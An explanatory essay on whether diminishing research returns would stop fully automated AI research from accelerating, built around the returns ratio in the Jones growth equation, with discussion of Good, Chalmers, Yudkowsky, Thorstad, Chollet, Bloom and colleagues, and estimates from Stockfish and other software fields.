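# Would diminishing returns stop AI from accelerating its own improvement?

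## What is the returns ratio, and why does it matter whether it exceeds one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of improving AI, such as writing code, generating training data and running experiments. If they came to do all of it, each improvement would add to the research capacity available for the next one, and progress might speed up even without more human staff or hardware. Diminishing returns work against this speedup, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later gains take more work.

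The returns ratio, r, is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. Research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI systems that act as researchers, and computing power for experiments. Under simplifying assumptions, fully automated AI research speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one.

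The difference matters mainly because of time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat a runaway loop of this kind as plausible and expect that it would leave people very little calendar time to notice problems and react. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. They argue that it could make hardware a poor guide to what the leading developers have, while most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware.

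### Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky on returns

The idea that AI could accelerate its own improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

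Good's "unquestionably" does not follow from his premise that a better machine can build a better successor, because the premise doesn't specify how much better the successor would be or how long the work would take. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, arguing that a machine may be able to improve on itself without producing an explosion, because ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short.

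Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined what Good's argument requires. He imagined a sequence of machines, each designed by the one before and more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed step. The sequence continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He wrote that it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if intelligence correlates poorly with design skill, or if returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that last example, the total gain would level off at about 21 per cent.

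The proportionality thesis covers the size of each step but not how long it takes. A sequence of machines could satisfy it and still slow down in calendar time if each machine took longer to build than the last. The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as the logarithm of that measure. This is a large part of why later modellers turned to efficiency, which has a natural unit. Efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the computing power, however intelligence is defined.

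The comparison with a threshold of one comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which opens with the first human-made critical fission reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started the reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The key quantity was the neutron multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. As the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose and then flattened each time, until k passed one and the level kept climbing. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes.

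Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He expected an "intelligence fizzle" if k is below one, an "intelligence combustion" resembling ordinary economic growth if k is slightly above one, and an "intelligence explosion" if k is well above one. He said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also noted that a capable agent looks for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do nothing about a rod that absorbs their neutrons, a difference that favours acceleration.

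The pile is a useful but imperfect analogy for the returns ratio. A chain reaction grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, when k is fixed anywhere above one, but AI efficiency does so only when r equals exactly one. Its doubling times shrink if r is above one and lengthen if r is below one. Even with r below one, efficiency keeps rising, whereas a chain reaction with k below one dies away or settles at a fixed level.

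### The Jones equation

Most recent models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. In the form that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it, with E standing for research effort, it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises at a given moment.
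- E is the research effort under way at that moment.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress. It sets the overall pace and has no bearing on whether the pace rises or falls.
- λ (lambda), which is at most one, allows for duplication. When λ is one, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. When λ is 0.5 they produce only 1.41 times as much, because they repeat one another's work and lose time to coordination. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".
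- β (beta) is idea difficulty, or how strongly past progress reduces the proportional gain from further research. Ord calls this the "fishing-out effect".

The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Doubling effort multiplies this growth rate by 2 to the power λ. Doubling efficiency, with effort unchanged, multiplies it by 2 to the power −β. If β is one, for example, the growth rate halves once a fixed team has doubled efficiency.

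Jones had human researchers in mind. With a constant number of them and β above zero, growth slows indefinitely, and steady exponential growth requires a research workforce that itself grows exponentially. The growth rate stays constant only when the gain from extra effort exactly offsets the added difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. That quotient is the returns ratio:

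$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

When effort has been growing at a steady exponential rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so λ/β is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, which is how r was defined above. This gives a way to estimate r while humans still do the research. If effort doubles every two years, r is 2 when efficiency doubles every year and about 0.67 when efficiency doubles every three years.

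Eth and Davidson use reasoning and indirect evidence to defend the assumption that a fixed number of doublings in one quantity goes with a fixed number in the other. Researchers find easier ideas first, and an algorithmic idea tends to improve efficiency by a proportion, such as a factor of two, rather than by a fixed amount. Many industries also show "experience curves", in which each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by a roughly constant percentage; the pattern has held for decades for solar panels and transistors. Experience curves track production, not research, so they support the assumption only loosely. Eth and Davidson concede this, and they list the assumption among those more likely to be wrong in a way that would overturn their whole analysis.

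### When AI supplies the research effort

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, provided that the gain applies to running AI systems as well as to training them. Research effort is then proportional to A. Putting A in place of E in the Jones equation, and collecting the constants into a single k (unrelated to the k of the fission pile), gives:

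$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of A now acts on the growth rate twice. It doubles the research force, which multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ, and it makes the next improvement harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power −β. The net factor is 2 to the power (λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress feeds on itself. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, or equivalently:

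$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This can happen even if nothing outside the loop grows. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation. Automating every research task changes who does the work, but whether progress then accelerates still depends on the returns.

Measures of returns differ between papers. Ord uses r for the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds one exactly when the returns ratio, λ/β, does, because both conditions reduce to λ > β, but the two values usually differ. With λ at one and β at 0.5, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5, so a 2 in one paper and a 1.5 in another may reflect the same λ and β. With λ at one and β at 1.43, the returns ratio is 0.7 and the exponent is 0.57. The "total elasticity" in Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to Ord's exponent when their model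 is written in the Jones form. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another produces.)

### Harder research does not imply slower progress

In the Jones equation, each gain needs more effort than the last whenever β is above zero, but the loop slows down only when β is above λ, which is a much stronger condition. If β is between zero and λ, research keeps getting harder while progress keeps getting faster.

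Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and a certain number of papers doubles the AI's efficiency. At first there is one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling needs two papers, so it takes two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen. Two researchers take three months to write the six, and four researchers take four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling needs three papers, and that the requirement keeps rising by half each time. Research still gets harder, but two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

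The returns ratio equals one, the dividing line, when the requirement doubles each time. The ratio is about 0.63 if the requirement triples each time and about 1.7 if it grows by half. Returns diminish in both cases.

Rising research budgets therefore do not by themselves rule out acceleration. If a field has to spend more every year to keep up the same rate of improvement, β is above zero. Showing that r is below one requires evidence that research effort has doubled more times than output. Knowing only that AI companies employ many more researchers than they did five years ago is not enough to tell whether r is above or below one.

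The opposite mistake is to assume that every doubling of computing speed requires the same amount of research, which sets β at zero. Chalmers and Ord both describe an example, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument that AI researchers could drive computing speed to infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles after two years of research, and the researchers are programs that run on the new computers. The next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord points out that keeping chips on their historical trend has taken ever more labour and capital. Solomonoff's case is therefore extreme, because with any fishing-out effect each doubling would take more than half as long as the one before.

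### How quickly progress speeds up or slows down

How far r lies from one determines how sharply the pace changes. With λ equal to one, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next by:

$$2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

As in the toy model, each doubling takes 2 to the power 1/r times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2 to the power 1/r, divided by two, times as long as the last. That factor is about 1.35 for r = 0.7, exactly 1 for r = 1, about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and about 0.71 for r = 2. In the table, the first doubling takes one month in every case.

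| r | Growth in research needed per doubling | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ×2.69 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 3.28 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | ×2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | ×1.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | ×1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

More duplication, meaning a lower λ, would bring all these multipliers closer to one. If λ were 0.5 and r still 0.7, each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the last instead of 1.35 times. At r = 2, the multiplier would be 0.84 instead of 0.71. Whether doublings get longer or shorter depends only on r, but how quickly they do so also depends on λ.

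If the growth in the rows with r above one continued indefinitely, the doubling times would shrink so fast that their sum would be finite, and efficiency would reach infinity after about 9.2 months at r = 1.2 and about 3.4 months at r = 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. He compares such a point to the singularities in physical models, which are signs that some unmodelled effect must take over before then. An equation can fail near such a point even if it fits a large part of the earlier trajectory well.

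In the row with r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never end. Efficiency rises roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.3, which is slower than any exponential. In the Jones equation, diminishing returns can therefore slow AI progress without limit but never stop it. If progress did stop, the cause would be something outside the equation, such as a physical limit on what a given chip can do, or returns that diminish faster than a constant β allows.

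### Fast progress with a ratio below one

Full automation would probably speed up research at first by adding far more researchers, even if progress did not accelerate afterwards. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years of their writing. They estimate, with wide uncertainty, that AI efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guess that the first fully automated research force might shorten this to a month or two.

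If the ratio is below one, this advantage wears off. Suppose automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast, with r at 0.7 and λ at one. Each doubling of efficiency then slows the pace by a factor of 1.35, so the pace returns to its original level after about 7.75 doublings, when efficiency has risen a little over 200-fold. If efficiency previously doubled every six months, the speedup lasts about eighteen months. The old pace would have produced an eightfold gain in that time.

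If λ is one, a speed-up by a factor F wears off after efficiency has risen by a factor of F to the power r/(1 − r). Eth and Davidson's guess implies a three- to sixfold speed-up, which would wear off after a 13-fold to 65-fold gain in efficiency if r is 0.7. The result is very sensitive to r. A tenfold speed-up wears off after a tenfold gain if r is 0.5, but after a billionfold gain if r is 0.9, and the supply of possible improvements might well run out before then.

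Eth and Davidson consider a similar case, in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software takes one month. The software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and much more slowly afterwards. Very roughly, they equate that year's improvement with the current annual growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from all sources, including new hardware and higher spending. They do not find the later slowdown reassuring, because the same relative growth would be happening to systems that could already do AI research unaided.

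How much the threshold matters depends on how much room for improvement remains. If the first doubling again takes one month, the first five take 5.9 months at r = 0.9 and 4.0 months at r = 1.2, a difference that an outside observer could easily miss. Thirty doublings take more than nine years at r = 0.9 and about nine months at r = 1.2. The size of the initial speed-up will therefore matter more than whether r exceeds one if software on fixed chips has only a few doublings left, but if dozens remain, r will largely determine how long they take.

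### What the calculation assumes

The derivation treats AI systems as the only researchers because, as Ord notes, it sets research labour equal to computing power multiplied by efficiency. While people still do some of the tasks, doubling the number of AI systems less than doubles the research effort, and progress can come to depend on the tasks people do.

It also holds the stock of chips fixed while letting research effort rise in proportion to efficiency. Fixing the number of chips makes the result conservative in one respect, since companies would in practice keep buying hardware. But research effort may rise more slowly than assumed, because it includes computing power for experiments, and a growing population of AI researchers would have to share the same machines. Better algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need, but whether they do so fast enough is an empirical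 question. Past estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so they may not apply once that growth stops.

A third assumption is that r stays constant, which cannot hold forever. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually and to reach zero at the physical limits, where further research would bring no improvement. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant elasticities, and they allow for growth spurts in which AI research accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating. In his case for a fizzle, Yudkowsky argues that if performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing and the process converges very quickly. Assuming a constant r rules out that case. The equation also treats progress as continuous, whereas real AI systems arrive in generations that take time to train.

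Finally, the model treats better AI as more AI, so a doubling of efficiency means twice as many researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the outcome an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and says that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But the model might instead overestimate the gains from adding researchers. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Eth and Davidson include new abilities by counting an improvement in capability as one doubling if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. The equation then still applies, but estimating r for capabilities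 requires knowing how many ordinary AI researchers one better researcher is worth.

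## Do maturing research fields show that effort must outrun gains?

The Jones equation gives the threshold for acceleration but does not show which side of it AI research falls on. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite older fields. Research budgets in medicine, farming and semiconductors have grown for decades, and none of these fields has shown the runaway improvement Good described. The sceptics infer that AI research would also need ever more effort for the same gains, and that progress would slow once AI had to supply that effort itself.

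François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made the broadest version of this argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He considered science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, since it produces knowledge and instruments, including faster computers, that scientists use to do more science. The number of researchers doubles roughly every 15 to 20 years. Yet Chollet judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine has improved at a linear pace for decades. He concluded that science makes roughly linear progress from exponentially growing resources, and that a self-improving AI would do the same.

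Chollet gave several reasons for this pattern. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries, so later researchers must work far harder for a result of similar importance. Coordination gets harder as a field grows, because the number of possible links between N researchers is N(N − 1)/2, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Newcomers also spend longer in training and then work on narrower topics. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet made the more general claim that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck on human intelligence. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

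If Chollet is literally right that progress stays linear while effort grows exponentially, each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount, which is a shrinking proportion of what already exists. For AI, the returns ratio would then fall towards zero, as in Yudkowsky's logarithmic fizzle. But progress in physics has no agreed unit, so comparing two half-centuries is a matter of judgement. Science is also a weak feedback loop, because a discovery does not add scientists in the way that an efficiency gain adds AI researchers. Universities, companies and governments decide how many scientists to employ, and the scientists' brains stay much the same. The history of science is therefore evidence about how much more effort discoveries come to require, but it contains little evidence about a process in which discoveries supply the researchers.

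### Thorstad's argument from falling research productivity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people, typically by two or three orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

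His main premise about diminishing returns is that research productivity, the progress a given amount of research produces, falls as a field matures. He cites drug development, where US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

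Thorstad then argues that AI research would follow the same pattern even if AI systems did it. He writes that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", because any sensible researcher, human or artificial, takes the easier discoveries first. He infers that even a small decline in productivity, compounded over many cycles of self-improvement, would put substantial downward pressure on growth.

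The inference is weaker than it looks, because AI's contribution to research effort compounds over the same cycles. Thorstad himself explains in a footnote that falling research productivity concerns how much a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI systems could supply. His premise therefore shows only that β is above zero, but a slowdown requires β to be above λ.

He considers sustained acceleration across several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have to provide the evidence, though he does not claim to have proved an explosion impossible. Showing that acceleration is compatible with diminishing returns would not satisfy him. His standard is reasonable for anyone predicting an explosion, but it doesn't support a confident prediction that progress will slow.

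### How economists measure research productivity

The semiconductor figure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is the main quantitative source for this debate. They define research productivity as the proportional growth rate of some measure of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. If a field improves by 2 per cent a year with 100 researchers and later needs 200 to maintain that rate, its research productivity has halved.

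Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. So the measure covers equipment as well as staff, and a rise in scientists' pay does not count as a rise in effort.

They studied single products to test a possibility that national statistics cannot rule out. In some theories of growth, a larger economy makes more kinds of goods and spreads its researchers across them, so total research can rise while the amount and productivity of research on each good stay constant. The record of one crop or one kind of chip can rule this out.

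The table gives some of their main results, with the returns ratio worked out from their values of β.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
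| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Soybeans and wheat resemble corn, with returns ratios between about 0.15 and 0.27. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly, but only if research on crop protection counts as effort. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of publications or clinical trials, and found that productivity fell at rates ranging from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent a year. The medical results cannot be converted into a returns ratio, because a yearly count of new drugs or years of life saved is not a proportional improvement in an existing level of efficiency. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the US in a follow-up, according to Nintil, a blog on the economics of science.

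β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which the measured technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year, which gives a β of 0.19. For the economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year while total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by about 1.65 per cent a year, which gives 3.1.

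Taking r as 1/β sets λ at one, which assumes no duplication. This hardly matters for chips. Their density grew at a steady rate, and r then equals density's growth rate divided by effort's, whatever λ is. The economy's growth slowed over the period, so its r depends slightly on λ and would be about 0.28 with λ at 0.5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same 0.32 for the US economy and reports a median of about 0.25 from its own replication.

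### How chips combine falling productivity with a ratio of five

Semiconductors are Thorstad's example of declining research productivity in computing, and they have the highest ratio in the table. Chip density doubled about every two years, or between 21 and 22 times over the period. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. Effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold for r to be below one.

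Research effort in the US economy rose by a similar amount, 23-fold, or about four and a half doublings. Total factor productivity rose only a little more than threefold, which is fewer than two doublings. The large difference in r between chips and the economy therefore comes almost entirely from how much each improved.

The chip result also holds if the count of researchers is far off. An early draft of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that chip research had grown more than 75-fold. That would be a little over six doublings of effort, and r would still be about 3.5.

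Small declines in productivity add up over many cycles, as Thorstad writes, but whether they stop the acceleration depends on how small they are. Suppose efficiency doubled ten times, so that the same hardware could run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, and λ was one. If AI research had the β of chip density, 0.2, a given percentage improvement would take four times as much research as at the start, and progress would be 256 times as fast. With the economy's β of 3.1, the same improvement would take about two billion times as much research, and progress would be about two million times slower than at the start.

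Cunningham and colleagues cite the same evidence for a different threshold, which is easy to confuse with r. They ask whether a technology's growth would speed up with a fixed number of researchers, and they conclude that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fall well short. Growth would speed up only if β were below zero, meaning that past progress makes further progress easier. Chips have a β of 0.2, so they fail this test, but they would pass the test for a closed loop, in which each doubling of the technology also doubled the number of researchers.

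### Whether the unit of progress decides the answer

Bloom and colleagues measure progress as percentage growth. *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of their paper by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were roughly 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that the next doubling would take 25 times as many researchers, since it would add another 32 million times the original density. In absolute terms, each researcher's output has risen more than a millionfold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the same doubt about the word "harder", which is accurate in the specification the economists chose but need not be in another.

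For an economist describing growth, the choice is partly a matter of convention. An AI feedback loop narrows it, because what matters there is how much additional research effort each gain supplies. Suppose that one doubling of some measure of progress produces m doublings of research effort. The condition for acceleration is then:

$$m \times r > 1$$

If the measure is algorithmic efficiency, m is one under the simple model's assumptions, so a percentage measure is the right one. For any other measure, r means little until someone has estimated m.

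Semiconductors show how much the choice of measure can matter. Bloom and colleagues also measured the industry's progress by its total factor productivity, which gave a β of 0.4 and therefore a ratio of 2.5, half the ratio for chip density. The ratio was lower because productivity had doubled fewer times than chip density, not because the industry had become worse at research.

Thorstad argues that the choice of unit counts against acceleration, because intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers have improved. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence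 were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he doubts that this makes sense. In terms of the condition above, he is arguing that m is low, meaning that doubling computing power much less than doubles useful intelligence.

Part of this argument again depends on the choice of scale. Performance in chess and Go is measured in Elo points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his critics to supply a metric that shows consistent exponential improvement, and in games the odds of winning would meet that requirement. But those odds are not obviously a better guide to research ability than Elo points, and he could fairly reply that a metric chosen because it rises exponentially proves nothing about research.

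Thorstad's argument also applies more to making each system more intelligent than to running more systems. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of unchanged ability, the extra effort does not depend on how computing power affects intelligence. Duplicated work or a shortage of computing power for experiments could waste some of that effort, but his evidence on games and weather forecasts does not show how much.

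### Frictions that belong to people

The history of a research field reflects its people and institutions as well as the difficulty of its problems. Two of Chollet's explanations, longer training and harder coordination, concern people. Thorstad concedes "a sliver of truth" here, because maintaining a large stock of knowledge is one cause of falling research productivity and AI systems excel at it. A human scientist spends years reaching the frontier of a field, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI researcher as many times as the hardware allows. Software research also avoids some delays found in other fields, such as the growing seasons that plant breeders wait for and the clinical trials that drug developers have to run on people.

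If AI researchers avoided some of these human frictions, their returns would be better than the human record suggests. The correction needed varies greatly between fields. For the US economy, β would have to fall from 3.1 to below one, so human frictions would have to account for more than two-thirds of the measured difficulty. For corn, counting only seed research, they would have to account for about 86 per cent. No one has shown that they are that large. Chips need no correction, because the ratio is already above one.

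AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to think of similar ideas, whereas a thousand people differ in education and temperament. Thorstad's main reply also still holds: faster learning and easier communication help a researcher work through the remaining problems, but these are harder because the easy ones have already been solved.

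### The choice of comparison field

Like chips, AI software has a measurable engineering target, and engineers can combine many separate improvements that each raise performance by some percentage. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, a faster pace than chip density ever sustained for long. That alone does not show that r is above one, because spending on AI research has also grown much faster than spending on chip research did.

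One can defend the comparison with the wider economy on the grounds that research ability also has many parts. Total factor productivity averages over activities that improve at very different speeds, and the slow ones hold down the total. If an AI researcher needs judgement, experimental skill and an understanding of unfamiliar problems as well as efficient code, a doubling of efficiency on a fixed benchmark may overstate the improvement in its research ability. The comparison is still loose, because the economy-wide figure includes haircuts and house-building, whose slow progress has little to do with the difficulty of finding better algorithms.

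The measured fields are not a random sample either, because economists need decades of consistent data on both research and results. This favours old, successful fields over new or abandoned ones. Chips became a standard example because their transistor density kept doubling, so choosing them favours a high ratio of gains to effort. Choosing crops may favour a low one, since an acre of plants can capture only so much sunlight.

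A field's age also matters. Thorstad accepts that research productivity may stay constant or even rise early in a field's life, and he uses this point against Chalmers. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example samples a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The same caution applies to a sceptic who samples drug development or farming after decades of intensive work.

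It is unclear where AI falls on that scale. Thorstad points out that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, and that the algorithms may already be close to the best achievable. The gains in training efficiency up to 2026 suggest that AI had not reached such a limit when he wrote, but they do not show how much room remains. Nor can a field's average ratio be used to predict when it will reach a physical limit. The ratio of five for chips is an average over forty years of steady doublings, and Thorstad notes that most forecasters expect those doublings to end within the decade or think they have already ended, as transistors approach the size of atoms.

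He also gives the example of world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite in 2026. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations now expects the total to level off at around 11 billion. Likewise, a ratio above one in today's AI research would apply only to the range of improvement that the data cover.

Economists have found research getting harder almost everywhere they have measured it, so β is very likely above zero for AI research too. The older fields provide no comparable reason to think r is below one. The ratios in Bloom and colleagues range from 0.14 for corn to about 5 for chip density, so the threshold of one falls within the range. The case for placing AI software nearer one end rests on its resemblance to the fields at that end.

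## What returns have been measured in software and AI research?

Returns in older fields vary widely, and those for AI software could fall anywhere between those for corn and computer chips. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate r from software itself, studying a chess engine, image recognition, language models and a few other kinds of program. Most of their central estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, and most of their uncertainty intervals include 1.

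### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimator uses the condition for steady growth in the Jones equation. If g_E is the growth rate of research effort and g_A the growth rate of efficiency, steady growth requires λ times g_E to equal β times g_A, so:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

These are continuous growth rates, so a threefold rise in a year counts as the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10.

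When growth is not steady, λ times g_E and β times g_A differ by the proportional rate at which g_A is itself rising or falling, and the quotient picks up an error:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_E} = r - \frac{1}{\beta g_E}\,\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}$$

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth overestimates r when efficiency growth is slowing down and underestimates it when efficiency growth is speeding up. In the extreme case, a research team of constant size is still improving efficiency, so its effort growth is zero and the quotient is infinite, however hard the research has become. If a field suddenly starts hiring faster, effort growth jumps at once but efficiency growth takes several years to catch up, and until then the quotient is too low.

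Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this quotient the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. A researcher with frequent records of both effort and efficiency can instead fit the Jones equation to the whole history. This approach allows for random variation and doesn't require steady growth, but few areas of software have such records.

### The chess engine Stockfish

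Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is the main exception. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds, and they publish a rule for converting Elo points into computing time. By that rule, a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the rule to convert the ratings from 2013 to 2024 into 255 estimates of algorithmic efficiency over time. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

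The best fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for a returns ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If AI research resembled Stockfish's development, progress on fixed chips would slow. However, the estimated ratio is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of one.

The naive method gives a very different estimate of 2.4, found by dividing the 55 per cent annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests. This method gives too high a figure when efficiency growth is slowing, and the fitted values imply that efficiency's growth rate was falling by roughly 15 per cent a year. An analyst who had only the two average growth rates would have predicted a rapid acceleration.

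The chess result has its own weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out reverse causation, in which developers run more tests because the engine is improving quickly. Much of the progress came in one jump in 2020, when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a small neural network. The count of tests also measures experiments more than people, whereas the other software estimates count people or their publications.

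### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only average rates of improvement. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision (2012–2022) and every 11 months in reinforcement learning (2015–2019), where a program learns by trial and error. It doubled every two years in SAT solvers (1997–2018), which search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and about every six years in linear programming (1998–2018), a standard method of optimisation. They measured effort as the number of different people who had published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

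One growth rate cannot determine the several unknowns in the Jones equation, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a deliberately vague distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on the single observation for each field. The resulting median estimates of r were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming.

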